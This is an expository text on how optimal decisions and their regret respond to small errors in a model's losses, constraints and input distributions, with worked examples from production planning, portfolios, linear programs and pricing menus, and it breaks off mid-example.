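Some features of a decision can be stable even when the whole decision is not. Suppose two plants must together produce about 10 units, and the loss from producing x₁ and x₂ is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)². Every split of 10 units is optimal, so the optimal total is fixed but the split is not. If d is the distance from a decision to the nearest optimal split, the loss is exactly 2d². *Well-Behavior, Well-Posedness and Nonsmooth Analysis* (Penot, 1998) shows that any convex quadratic loss with a minimum grows at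 least in proportion to the squared distance to the nearest optimal decision. In infinite dimensions, this result assumes that the range of the quadratic's operator is closed.

An error that slightly lowers the first plant's costs may shift all production there, but the optimal total stays close to 10. In general, if a uniformly continuous quantity, such as a total, has the same value at every optimal decision, it changes continuously even if the decision jumps. The modeller can then recommend the total and let someone else choose the split for other reasons.

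### How far the optimiser can move

Continuity gives no indication of how large a small change in the decision is. For a rate, we need to know how sharply the loss curves. A differentiable loss is strongly convex with modulus μ > 0 if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) + (μ/2)|y − x|²

for all x and y. If f has second derivatives, μ is a lower bound on its curvature in the flattest direction, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.

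**If the gradient is wrong by at most δ.** Write the inequality for x and y, write it again with the two exchanged, and add. This gives

(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ|x − y|².

Let x* minimise f and let x′ minimise the true loss g, with no constraints. Then ∇f(x*) = 0 and ∇g(x′) = 0, so ∇f(x′) has length at most δ. Substituting x′ and x* for x and y gives

μ|x′ − x*|² ≤ ∇f(x′) · (x′ − x*) ≤ δ|x′ − x*|.

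Dividing by μ|x′ − x*| gives |x′ − x*| ≤ δ/μ.

**If the loss is wrong by at most ε**, the true optimiser x′ has an assumed loss of at most f(x*) + 2ε, as shown earlier. Since ∇f(x*) = 0, strong convexity gives f(x′) ≥ f(x*) + (μ/2)|x′ − x*|². Together, these bounds give (μ/2)|x′ − x*|² ≤ 2ε, so |x′ − x*| ≤ 2√(ε/μ).

The chemical process with loss (x − 80)² has μ = 2. If the model leaves out a heating cost of 0.1 per degree, its gradient is wrong by 0.1, so the best temperature moves by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 degrees. The true optimum is 79.95, so the bound is exact.

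If the engineer knows only that the loss is accurate to within 0.1, the bound is 2√(0.1/2), or about 0.45 degrees. Making the loss a hundred times more accurate, to within 0.001, reduces the bound only tenfold, to 0.045. The bound is loose because the error can have any shape. For example, if the model's loss is 0.1 too low around 80 degrees and 0.1 too high at a narrow dip in the true loss at 80.45, the two temperatures have the same true loss. A bound on the gradient rules out such a dip, so it helps to know whether an error is a smooth trend or could vary sharply from one decision to the next.

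The modulus μ depends only on the direction in which the loss curves least. Suppose the process also has a pressure y, and the loss is (x − 80)² + 0.01(y − 50)². Then μ falls to 0.02, and a gradient error of 0.1 could move the optimiser by 5. An error of that size in the slope for pressure does move the optimal pressure by 5, but in the slope for temperature it moves the optimal temperature by only 0.05. A separate bound for each control is more useful here than a single μ, which also changes with the units of measurement.

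The first bound also gives a solver a stopping rule. If f is strongly convex, a decision x is within |∇f(x)|/μ of the optimiser, so a small gradient shows that the solver is close. Penot warns against using the gradient this way for other losses and gives the example 1 − exp(−x²), whose only minimiser is 0. At x = 5 the slope is about 0.00000000014, but the loss is almost 1, its upper limit. The problem is Tikhonov well-posed, so the failure is due to the stopping rule.

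A unique optimiser can vary continuously with the inputs and still be very sensitive to small errors in them. If the loss is x⁴, an error of 0.004 in the slope moves the optimiser by 0.1, and an error of 0.000004 moves it by 0.01. The ratio of movement to error rises from 25 to 2,500, and it grows without limit as the error shrinks, because x⁴ has no curvature at 0.

Both bounds also hold for a fixed convex feasible set, but they can fail if the constraints are wrong. In Royset's problem, the loss x² + 1 is strongly convex with modulus 2, and the best decision for input u is 3 − √(1 − u). As u rises from 0.9999 to 1, the decision moves from 2.99 to 3, which is 100 times the change in u.

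### Smooth problems with binding constraints

When a constraint can move, its shadow price helps to determine how the decision responds. At an optimiser of a smooth problem, under suitable conditions,

∇f(x) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x) = 0,

where λⱼ ≥ 0 is the shadow price of constraint j. A constraint binds if it holds with equality, and the others have a price of zero. If we know which constraints bind, we can write gⱼ(x) = 0 for each of them and obtain as many equations as unknowns.

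The implicit function theorem then applies. If the matrix of the equations' derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible, the decision and the shadow prices are differentiable functions of the input, and solving one set of linear equations gives their rates of change. The classical conditions for this are:

- **Linearly independent gradients.** No binding constraint's gradient is a combination of the others', so there is only one set of shadow prices.
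- **Second-order sufficiency.** The function f + Σ λⱼgⱼ, called the Lagrangian, curves upwards in every direction that keeps the binding constraints at equality to first order.
- **Strict complementarity.** Every binding constraint has a positive shadow price, so it still binds after a small enough change and the list of equations stays correct.

Suppose the chemical process has a safety limit of 80 degrees and a loss of (x − θ)², where x is the temperature. The best temperature is the smaller of θ and 80. At θ = 85, the limit binds with a shadow price of 10, and a small error in θ doesn't change the best temperature. At θ = 75, the limit is slack, and the best temperature changes by the same amount as θ. At θ = 80, the limit binds with a shadow price of zero, so strict complementarity fails. The best temperature has a kink there and no derivative, but it never changes by more than θ does.

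Robinson's 1980 condition, strong regularity, covers such kinks. It keeps the optimality conditions as a mixture of equations and inequalities, so we don't need to know in advance which constraints will bind. To check it, we replace the functions in these conditions with their linear approximations at the solution and add small errors to the right-hand sides. The solution is strongly regular if this simpler system always has exactly one solution nearby, and that solution moves at most in proportion to the errors. Robinson proved that the solution of the original problem then also moves at most in proportion to small changes in the input.

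For ordinary smooth constraints, the optimal decision changes continuously if the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent and a stronger second-order condition holds. This condition requires the Lagrangian to curve upwards in every direction that, to first order, keeps the constraints with positive shadow prices at equality. Binding constraints with a price of zero do not limit the directions to check, because a small error in the inputs might make them slack.

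When the gradients are only just independent, the best plan can still be very sensitive to small errors. Suppose wheat takes 1.01 days of labour per hectare instead of 2, and the farm has 100.5 days. The land and labour limits still meet at 50 hectares of each crop, but they are now almost parallel. At w = 502 this corner is the best plan. With an extra 0.1 hectares of land, the best plan has 40 hectares of wheat and 60.1 of barley. The change in wheat area is proportional to the error in land area, as the theory requires, but it is a hundred times as large.

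### Tilt stability and full stability

Rockafellar and colleagues developed stability tests that cover the many models with kinks in their losses or constraints whose shadow prices are not unique. Tilting a loss f means replacing it with f(x) − v · x for some small v, which amounts to a small error in the loss per unit of each component of the decision. An optimiser x* is tilt-stable if, among decisions close to x*, the tilted problem has a single best decision that moves at most in proportion to v.

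Benko and Rockafellar (2026), in *Variational Sufficiency and Solution Stability in Optimization*, recall that tilt stability is equivalent to a hidden form of strong convexity, given a technical condition that smooth losses and convex losses both satisfy. The loss need not be convex, but there must be a strongly convex function that never exceeds it near x* and that matches its value and slopes at every nearby decision where the loss has a slope close to zero. These are the only decisions that a small tilt can make optimal.

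For example, |x| − x² curves downwards on both sides of 0. For x between −1/3 and 1/3, it is at least ½|x| + ½x², a strongly convex function with the same value at 0. A small tilt leaves 0 as the best nearby decision because the kink is steeper than the tilt. If the hidden convexity has modulus s, a tilt of slope v moves the optimiser by at most |v|/s, which is the earlier bound δ/μ for a constant error in the gradient.

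Full stability also covers changes in the model's other inputs, u, such as the limits in the constraints. It requires the best nearby decision to be unique and to move at most in proportion to the combined change in v and u. The new paper relates this to strong variational sufficiency, a condition based on an idea that Rockafellar introduced in 2019. The condition treats u as part of the decision and adds a penalty (e/2)|u|², with e as large as necessary. The result must have the hidden strong convexity in x and u together, after accounting for the shadow prices of u.

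For example, the loss x² + 4xu is not convex in x and u together, but adding 5u², the penalty with e = 10, makes it strongly convex. The penalty does not change the best x for a given u, which is −2u. It is used only to show that this decision responds stably to u. For ordinary smooth constraints, strong variational sufficiency is equivalent to the strong second-order condition in Robinson's theory.

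Benko and Rockafellar prove that full stability and the technical condition together imply strong variational sufficiency if the problem satisfies a constraint qualification. For ordinary constraints, this qualification is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition. Strong variational sufficiency guarantees that the best nearby decision is unique, moves at most in proportion to a tilt, and changes continuously with u, though the decision may move more than proportionally to a change in u.

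Their counterexample is strongly convex in x and u together. With z = √(x² + u²), the loss is

¾z^(4/3) + z − x.

At u = 0, the best x is 0. When u is about 0.00042, the best x is about twice u, and when u is about 0.00000014, it is about seven times u. The ratio grows without limit as u approaches 0. The missing condition is a bound on the decision's rate of response to u throughout some neighbourhood of the assumed input. By the paper's second theorem, strong variational sufficiency gives full stability when this bound holds.

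The condition has to hold for every valid set of shadow prices, and Benko and Rockafellar give an example where it holds for only some of them. In a simplified version, the problem is to minimise z + ½y² subject to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ u − ½y². At u = 0 the only optimiser is y = z = 0. The two shadow prices can be any nonnegative numbers that add to 1, and the Lagrangian's curvature in the y direction is 1 minus the second price. The curvature is positive unless the second price is 1, so a modeller who checked only the prices the solver returned would probably conclude that the decision is stable. But a small error in the constraint, such as u = 0.005 instead of 0, makes every y from −0.1 to 0.1 optimal, with z = 0.005 − ½y².

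All these conditions are local, so they don't rule out a distant decision that is almost as good. Let the loss be (x² − 1)² + 0.001x. The best decision is close to −1, where the second derivative is about 8, so adding a small linear term cx moves the nearby minimum by about |c|/8. But another local minimum, near 1, is worse by only about 0.002. If the coefficient 0.001 is really −0.001, the best decision is near 1 instead.

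### Are most problems well-posed?

Ties and similar failures are rare in one mathematical sense. Revalski considers all problems with a continuous loss that is bounded below and a nonempty closed feasible set, within a complete metric space such as the space of lists of n real numbers. Two problems count as close if their feasible sets are close in Hausdorff distance and their losses are close everywhere. Revalski proves that most of these problems are well-posed, using the definition of "most" that comes from the French mathematician René Baire.

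A collection of problems is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every problem, and open if each member stays in it after any small enough change. A collection contains most problems, in Baire's sense, if it includes every problem that belongs to all the collections in some sequence of open and dense ones. In Revalski's proof, the nth collection in the sequence contains the problems whose near-optimal decisions, for some positive tolerance, lie in a region less than 1/n across. Small enough changes to a problem preserve this property, so the collection is open. To show that it is dense, Revalski alters a problem slightly so that a near-optimal decision becomes optimal, then adds to the loss a small multiple of the distance from that decision. For a small enough tolerance, all near-optimal decisions of the new problem lie close to that decision, so the new problem is in the nth collection.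 If a problem belongs to every collection, its near-optimal decisions close in on a single point as the tolerance shrinks, so it is well-posed.

The result depends on which problems the class contains. As Revalski points out, a property of most problems in a class need not hold for most problems in a subclass. Revalski proves a similar theorem for convex problems in a bounded region, but the theorem fails when the region is unbounded. For example, if the loss is zero everywhere on a line, every nearby convex problem also has ties everywhere, because a convex loss that stays within a fixed distance of zero along the whole line must be constant.

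The conclusion also depends on how the distance between problems is measured. Ioffe and Lucchetti describe results that restore it for convex losses on unbounded sets, provided that two losses count as close when they are close on bounded regions. But they also show that, with this distance, most continuous nonnegative losses on an unbounded space are ill-posed, because one can always lower such a loss far from the origin. This hardly changes the loss on bounded regions but creates rival decisions ever further away.

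"Most" in Baire's sense also differs from "with high probability". We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an interval of length 0.005, the second with an interval half as long, and so on. Together these intervals form an open, dense set of total length at most 0.01. We then repeat this with intervals a tenth as long, then a hundredth, and so on. The numbers covered in every round are "most" numbers in Baire's sense, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being one of them.

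Ioffe and Lucchetti therefore use porosity, a stricter notion of smallness that does imply probability zero in finite dimensions. In a broad class of quadratic problems, the ill-posed ones have zero volume in the space of coefficients. Another result covers finite-dimensional convex problems whose tilt and constraint limits may contain errors. Under a growth condition, almost all of these problems that are feasible and have a finite value have a unique optimal decision and unique shadow prices, and both change at most in proportion to the errors when the errors are small.

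These results are more reassuring but, like the one about almost all linear programs, they assume that coefficients vary freely, which coefficients estimated from counts don't. Suppose the true probability of high demand is 0.49 and the shop estimates it from 100 past weeks. The estimate is a whole number of hundredths and, if the weeks are independent, has about an 8% chance of being exactly 0.50, which creates a tie. Regulated prices and identical machines also create exact ties.

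A problem can also be well-posed and lie very close to a tie. The shop's problem is well-posed even at p = 0.49999. But when the true probability is 0.49, the shop's estimate from 100 weeks exceeds 0.5 about 38% of the time, and the shop then orders 200 units instead of 100. The farm's problem is also well-posed at w = 500.01, but an error of two pence can switch half its land from one crop to the other. As with yes-or-no decisions, comparing the distance to the nearest switch with the likely error is more useful than asking whether the problem is well-posed.

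The inequality behind Tikhonov's condition gives a test for any model with fixed constraints. Let ε be the largest plausible error in the loss of any feasible decision. For every plausible input, the best decision is then among those whose loss is within 2ε of the optimal value. For the shop, an error of 0.01 in p makes ε equal to 1, so the tolerance is 2. At p = 0.45, the decisions within this tolerance run from 98 to 120 units, which rules out a jump to 200. At p = 0.49, they include 200, so the test can't rule out the jump.

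The test is cautious because it allows for errors of any shape. At p = 0.45, the best order doesn't change if the error is at most 0.01. But the test detects distant rivals that local conditions miss. For the loss (x² − 1)² + 0.001x, the rival near 1 is worse by about 0.002, so the modeller can rule it out only if the loss is accurate to within about 0.001.

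## Measuring the loss from acting on a slightly wrong model

An input error can change the optimal decision a lot but cause little loss, as it does for the shop near p = 0.5. The loss from acting on a wrong model is called regret, and we can often put an upper limit on it without knowing the true optimum.

### A bound from the size of the error

Let f̂ be the assumed loss and f the true one, and suppose they differ by at most δ at every feasible decision. The modeller chooses x̂, which minimises f̂, while x* minimises f. By the inequality that linked Tikhonov's condition to Hadamard's, the regret f(x̂) − f(x*) is at most 2δ. This bound holds without convexity or a unique optimiser, even if x̂ is far from x*. If the solver stops at a decision whose assumed loss is within ε of the minimum, the bound becomes 2δ + ε.

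For the shop, an error of 0.02 in p changes the expected cost of any order by at most 2, so the regret is at most 4. The regret reaches 4 if the shop assumes p = 0.5 and breaks the tie by ordering 200, but the true p is 0.48. It then pays 52 on average when it could have paid 48.

The bound requires the error in the loss to be small, and a small error in an input does not guarantee that. If the town builds its flood wall exactly as high as the forecast water level, δ is 1,000 however slightly the water exceeds that level.

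The bound is often too cautious, because errors that affect all decisions equally cancel out. Write e(x) = f(x) − f̂(x) for the error at decision x. Since f̂(x̂) ≤ f̂(x*),

regret ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*).

If a firm's model omits a fixed fee of 30 that applies to every option, the error e is 30 for every option and the regret is zero, although the bound 2δ is 60. An analyst comparing projects should therefore put more effort into estimating the costs that differ between them than the costs they share.

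### Smooth losses and corners

A much smaller bound holds for smooth losses. Suppose that f̂ is strongly convex with modulus μ, that the feasible set is convex, and that δ here bounds the difference between the gradients of f and f̂. Let d be the distance between x̂ and x*.

By strong convexity, f̂(x*) is at least f̂(x̂) + (μ/2)d². Because the slope of the error is at most δ, the error changes by at most δd between the two decisions. Together these facts give

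regret ≤ δd − (μ/2)d².

We don't know d, but the right-hand side is largest at d = δ/μ, where it equals δ²/(2μ). That is the bound.

For the chemical process with the omitted heating cost of 0.1 per degree, μ is 2, so the regret is at most 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. The actual regret equals this bound, since the engineer's setting is 0.05 degrees too high and 0.05² = 0.0025. Doubling the omitted cost to 0.2 per degree would quadruple the regret to 0.01.

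A small error δ in the model moves the decision by an amount proportional to δ. A smooth loss is almost flat near its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that movement. The regret, which is the extra loss from acting on the wrong model, therefore shrinks with the square of δ, and mathematicians call it second order.

In a linear program, the objective is not flat around the optimum, so regret is first order in the error. Suppose the farm expects a hectare of wheat to earn slightly more than £500 and plants 50 hectares of it. If wheat really earns £490, the farm makes £49,500 instead of the £50,000 it would have made from barley alone, a regret of £500. If wheat earns £480, the regret is £1,000, so doubling the error doubles the regret. But a farm that expects £450 and gets £460 loses nothing, because barley alone is best at both prices. Small errors are therefore more harmful in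 a linear model than in a smooth one near a switch, but less harmful far from it.

### Two almost identical shares

The smooth bound has μ in the denominator, so the regret can be large when the loss curves very little in some direction. Portfolio choice is the standard example.

An investor divides money between a risk-free account and two companies' shares. Each share's yearly return has a standard deviation, or volatility, of 20%, and the correlation between the two is 0.99. The investor expects each to earn 5% a year more than the account. A common way to balance return against risk is to maximise

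m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ − (3/2) × (variance of the portfolio's return),

where m₁ and m₂ are the expected returns above the account's, w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of wealth in each share, and 3 measures the investor's aversion to risk. The result is the certain extra return that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio. The loss is minus this figure.

Setting the slopes to zero gives

w₁ = (m₁ − 0.99m₂) / (3 × 0.04 × 0.0199),

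and the same formula with m₁ and m₂ exchanged gives w₂. When both returns are 5%, each weight is 0.21. The table shows what happens when the investor overestimates the first return and the truth is still 5%. Values and regret are in percentage points a year.

| Assumed m₁ | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted value | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 5.1% | 0.63 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
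| 5.5% | 2.30 | −1.86 | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 6% | 4.40 | −3.94 | 3.35 | −1.05 | 2.09 |

A negative weight means selling borrowed shares. With an error of one percentage point, the investor buys shares worth 4.4 times their wealth, funding the purchase largely by selling the other company's shares, and expects a value of 3.35. The true value is −1.05, so the investor would have done better to leave everything in the account.

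This problem passes every continuity test. It has one optimiser, the weights are linear in the expected returns, and the regret falls with the square of the error. But it is poorly conditioned, so a small change in the input can cause a very large change in the solution.

The sensitivity arises because the two shares nearly always move together. Buying £1 of each adds a lot of risk, but buying £1 of the first and selling £1 of the second adds very little. The variance of the first combination is 199 times that of the second, so the loss curves 199 times as sharply in the first direction. This ratio of the greatest to the least curvature is the condition number, the largest factor by which this problem can magnify a relative error in the expected returns. In the last row of the table, the returns change by 14% and the weights by 1,990%, a magnification of about 141.

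A slope error causes a larger loss in a flatter direction, even though a wrong step of a given length loses less there. The decision moves until the curvature μ offsets the slope error δ, so halving the curvature doubles the length of the step, δ/μ. The regret, (μ/2)(δ/μ)², then doubles too. Here the smallest curvature is 0.0012 and the slope error is 0.01, so the regret is at most 4.2 points. The actual regret is half of that because the error lies only partly in the flat direction.

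### Evidence from portfolios

If short selling is banned, an investor who assumes 6% for the first share puts 0.50 in it and nothing in the second, and the regret is only 0.05 points. The decision is still very sensitive, since raising the first expected return from 5% to 5.051% is enough to remove the second share from the portfolio. But the investor loses little, because the two shares are nearly interchangeable and the constraint prevents large opposing bets.

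Best and Grauer (1991) found the same pattern in larger portfolios. With only a budget constraint, the weights, expected return and variance of an optimal portfolio could all be extremely sensitive to the assumed returns. When they also ruled out negative weights, the weights were still extremely sensitive, but the portfolio's returns were not. A surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half the assets from the portfolio.

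Some inputs need more care than others because errors in them cause larger losses. In a 1993 simulation based on ten Dow Jones stocks, Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba measured regret as a share of the optimal value. Errors in expected returns caused more than ten times as much regret as errors in variances, and more than twenty times as much as errors in covariances. The exact ratios are specific to those ten stocks in the 1980s. Expected returns are also the hardest of these inputs to estimate.

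How much an investor loses by relying on past data depends on the number of assets and the length of the record. Kan and Zhou, in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the expected loss when the investor estimates both the returns and the covariances. A simpler case gives the main idea. If the investor knows the covariances, faces no constraints, and estimates each expected return by its average over T independent years, the average regret is

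(number of assets) / (2 × risk aversion × T).

For the two shares and ten years of data, the average regret is 2/60, or 3.3 percentage points a year, about three times the optimal value. The investor needs 32 years of data to reduce the average regret to the optimal value. With 25 assets, reducing it to one percentage point a year takes 417 years of data.

The correlation does not appear in this formula because two effects cancel. A high correlation makes the weights more sensitive to the difference between the two expected returns, but it also makes estimates of that difference from past data more precise. If an analyst's forecasts are off by a percentage point whatever the correlation, nothing offsets the extra sensitivity, and anyone who relies on them will suffer the full effect of poor conditioning.

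DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared fourteen models for optimising a portfolio, including several that try to limit the effect of estimation error, with the rule of putting an equal share of wealth in each asset. Across seven datasets, none of the fourteen was consistently better than the equal-share rule on risk-adjusted return, value to the investor or the amount of trading required. They concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gain from optimal diversification.

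Equal weighting does well in this comparison because it uses no estimates, so estimation error cannot affect it. But its regret stays the same however much data the investor collects, while an optimised portfolio's regret falls. The result shows that the inputs were too inaccurate for optimisation to beat equal weighting, but leaves open whether it would with better inputs or a less sensitive model.

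### Plans that violate their constraints

All these bounds assume that the true constraints permit the chosen decision. This assumption often fails in linear programs, because their optimal plans usually lie at corners, where several constraints hold with equality. An unfavourable error in any one of those constraints makes the plan infeasible. If ten binding constraints contain independent errors, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the plan satisfies all ten only about once in a thousand cases.

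Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how serious such violations are on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. Their 2002 paper, *Robust optimization*, explains how they decided which coefficients could be wrong. They treated every coefficient in an equation as exact. In inequalities, they did the same for simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100, since a 1 or a 1/2 probably reflects the structure of the problem. The remaining coefficients were numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements or estimates. They changed these at random by up to 0.01% and checked the solver's original plan against the altered constraints.

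In 13 of the 90 programs, the plan violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of these the violation exceeded 100%, and in the worst case, a program called PILOT4, it reached 210,000% (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009). With errors of up to 1%, 27 of the 90 plans could severely violate a constraint.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and colleagues print one of these constraints with the solver's plan, which shows how a tiny error has such an effect. The constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. Under the plan, a term with an exact coefficient adds 104,958 and seven terms with uncertain coefficients subtract about 104,935. If those seven coefficients are all 0.1% larger in size, they subtract another 105 and the sum falls to about −82, a shortfall of 450% of the required value. With random errors of up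 to 0.1%, the plan violates the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases by more than 150%.

These percentages can mislead. The shortfall of 105 is 450% of the requirement but only 0.1% of the amounts on either side. If the constraint balances the stock of some material, a planner might be able to buy another 105 units at little cost, but if the requirement of 23.4 is a safety margin, the plan has lost all of it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not estimate the cost of the violations, so their counts measure infeasibility and cannot be converted into regret.

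For every program, they found that a plan could avoid the violations under errors of 0.1% while worsening the objective by less than 1%. The optimal value was therefore hardly sensitive to unfavourable errors of that size, even where the original plan failed badly, so testing only the value would not have revealed the problem.

An antenna design by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski shows a similar failure in the loss itself. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the engineer chooses how much to amplify each one. Its sensitivity should be close to 1 within 13 degrees of vertical, and as low as possible at angles less than 70 degrees above the horizon. The optimal design limits this unwanted sensitivity to 0.018. But when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each ring's amplification at random by up to 0.1%, the unwanted sensitivity ranged from 97 to 536 over a hundred trials. The optimal design must rely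 on very large signals that cancel one another, like the investor's opposing bets. A design that allowed for such errors had an unwanted sensitivity of about 0.065, whether or not the errors were present.

### A seller whose customers can switch

The investor's regret falls to zero as the model's error does. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, describe a problem in which regret need not disappear. A seller offers a menu of products and prices without knowing which kind of buyer will come, and the seller's model of buyers' tastes is slightly wrong. Buyers choose what is best for themselves, and a tiny difference in taste can make them switch to a product that is much less profitable for the seller.

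An example from *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this. The numbers here are chosen for convenience. A standard product is worth £100 to every buyer. Half the buyers want nothing better. The other half have tastes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer with taste u would pay £(100 + 40u) for a product tailored to that taste. A product tailored to a different taste s is worth £80 × |u − s| less to that buyer. Production costs nothing.

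A seller who knows this offers the standard product at £100 and a product for every taste s at £(100 + 40s). Buyers take the product that suits them best, and the average profit is £110.

Now suppose the seller's model contains only the tastes 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and the seller offers tailored products only for those tastes, at the same prices. To a buyer with taste 0.505, the products for 0.50 and 0.51 are each worth £119.80, but they cost £120 and £120.40. The buyer therefore takes the standard product, and the seller loses £20 because of a misfit of 20 pence. Every buyer whose taste falls between two of the model's tastes does the same, and the average profit drops to £100. A finer model doesn't help, because even with tastes a millionth apart, where the misfit is negligible, the tailored products still cost slightly more than they are worth to almost every buyer.

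The profit is so fragile because the seller has raised each price until the buyer is just willing to pay it. An incentive constraint requires a buyer to like the intended product at least as much as the alternatives. In the optimal menu these constraints hold with equality, so buyers are indifferent between the intended product and an alternative, and a small error in the model can make them switch. Here they switch to the standard product, which can be far less profitable, whereas a switch to a neighbouring product would cost the seller little.

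Madarász and Prat propose that the seller first find the best menu for the model, then give back a fixed fraction of the profit on each product. With a 2% discount, the standard product costs £98 and the product for taste 0.50 costs £117.60. The buyer with taste 0.505 now gains £2.00 from the standard product and £2.20 from the tailored one, so chooses the latter. The average profit is about £107. Taking a flat £2 off every price would fail, because the buyer would gain £2.00 from the standard product and only £1.80 from the tailored one.

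To choose the discount, let η be the most by which any product's value to a real buyer can differ from its value to the corresponding buyer in the model, with the largest possible profit scaled to 1. A discount rate r costs the seller at most r. It also limits the damage from switching. The real buyer's preference between two products can differ from the modelled buyer's by at most 2η, while the discount favours the more profitable product by r times the difference in profit. A buyer therefore switches to a less profitable product only if the difference is at most 2η/r. The total loss is at most

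r + 2η/r,

which is smallest at r = √(2η), where it equals 2√(2η). Madarász and Prat use this argument twice, once to compare the true optimum with the model's and once to compare the model's profit with what real buyers yield. The regret is thus at most 4√(2η), which goes to zero as the model improves.

The bound on the loss goes to zero slowly, so a modeller should check whether the guarantee is useful. With tastes 0.01 apart, the formula sets the discount at about 9%, which leaves an average profit just under £100, no better than with no discount. With tastes 0.0001 apart, it sets a discount of 0.9%, and the profit is about £109. The formula has to work for every problem with the same η, so a seller who knows more about the buyers can often choose a better rate. But Madarász and Prat also prove that any method that starts from the model's best menu and adjusts the prices needs some form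 of profit sharing. Without it, the method can leave a loss that does not go to zero as the model becomes more accurate.

### Choosing estimates by the decisions they lead to

The model that fits the data best may not be the one that leads to the least regret. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*. The true costs of three options are 1, 2 and 2. One model predicts costs of 10, 1.1 and 1, and another predicts 1, 3 and 100. The first model's predictions are much closer to the truth, but it recommends the third option, which has a regret of 1. The second recommends the first option, which is the best. The 2δ bound is 18 for the first model and 196 for the second, so it also ranks them the wrong way round.

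Bennouna and colleagues measure how misspecified a family of models is by the regret that remains when one uses the best model in the family. Multiplying all predicted costs by ten changes the prediction errors but not this regret, because the recommended decisions stay the same.

There are two common ways to fit a model for use in a decision. The first is to estimate its parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable, and then optimise the decision. The second, called integrated estimation, is to pick the parameters whose recommended decision would have had the lowest loss on the past data.

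Suppose a shop pays 1 for each unit left over and 9 for each unit short. Its best order is the quantity that demand stays below 90% of the time. The shop assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, for which this quantity is 2.30 times the mean, but demand is actually equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood gives the correct mean of 100 and an order of 230, at an expected cost of 130. Integrated estimation gives a mean of 61, which is far too low, but leads to the optimal order of 140, at an expected cost of 45. By Bennouna and colleagues' measure, the exponential family is not misspecified for this decision, because one of its members leads to the right order.

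If demand really is exponential with a mean of 100, the ranking reverses. With 100 observations, the average regret is about 2.7 under maximum likelihood and 4.5 under integrated estimation, compared with an optimal cost of 230. Maximum likelihood makes full use of every observation, whereas the integrated method depends mainly on how many observations lie above each possible order, and few do.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for general smooth problems. It splits the regret into three parts: one that remains however large the sample is, one that shrinks like 1/√n with n observations, and one that shrinks like 1/n. Integrated estimation never does worse than maximum likelihood on the first two parts. Maximum likelihood does at least as well on the third when the model is correct,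 and can still do better on it when the model is only slightly wrong.

In an earlier comparison from 2023, which considered only very large samples, maximum likelihood was better if the model was correct and integrated estimation was better if the model had any error, however small. Elmachtoub and colleagues remove this discontinuity by taking the sample size into account. In the shop's example, the integrated method's disadvantage under a correct model is about 185/n. It is therefore worth using when misspecification adds more than roughly 1.85 to the regret of maximum likelihood with 100 observations, or 0.02 with 10,000.

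## Testing models whose input is a probability distribution

The shop's forecast allowed only two levels of demand, so a single number, p, described it completely. Many models need a whole distribution of demand, rainfall or investment returns, and that input can be slightly wrong in infinitely many ways. Whether such a model is continuous depends heavily on how we measure the error.

### Distances between distributions

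Distributions converge weakly when the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. The Prokhorov distance measures how close two distributions are in this sense. It is at most ε if we can pair up all but ε of the probability in the two distributions so that paired outcomes are at most ε apart.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one into the other.

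| Pair of distributions | Prokhorov | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0; certainly 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Certainly 0; 0 with probability 0.99 and 10,000 with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

A ruler that is off by 0.001 could produce the first pair. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest possible, because "exactly 0" has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. In the second pair, no event's probability differs by more than 0.01, but 1% of the probability must be moved a distance of 10,000 to turn one distribution into the other.

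Convergence in total variation or in Wasserstein distance implies weak convergence, so continuity under weak convergence is the hardest of the three to obtain.

The suitable distance for measuring error in the input distribution depends on the loss. As shown earlier, regret is at most twice the largest error in any decision's expected loss. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, an error of t in total variation changes each expected loss by at most Bt, so the regret is at most 2Bt. If a unit change in the outcome changes the loss by at most K, an error of w in Wasserstein distance changes each expected loss by at most Kw, so the regret is at most 2Kw.

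### A small chance of an extreme outcome

Suppose an analyst estimates an unknown quantity ω by a number a and loses (ω − a)². The assumed distribution is even between −1 and 1. The best estimate is its mean, 0, and the expected loss is 1/3. Now mix this distribution with a weight of 1/n on the point n². The new mean is

(1 − 1/n) · 0 + (1/n) · n² = n.

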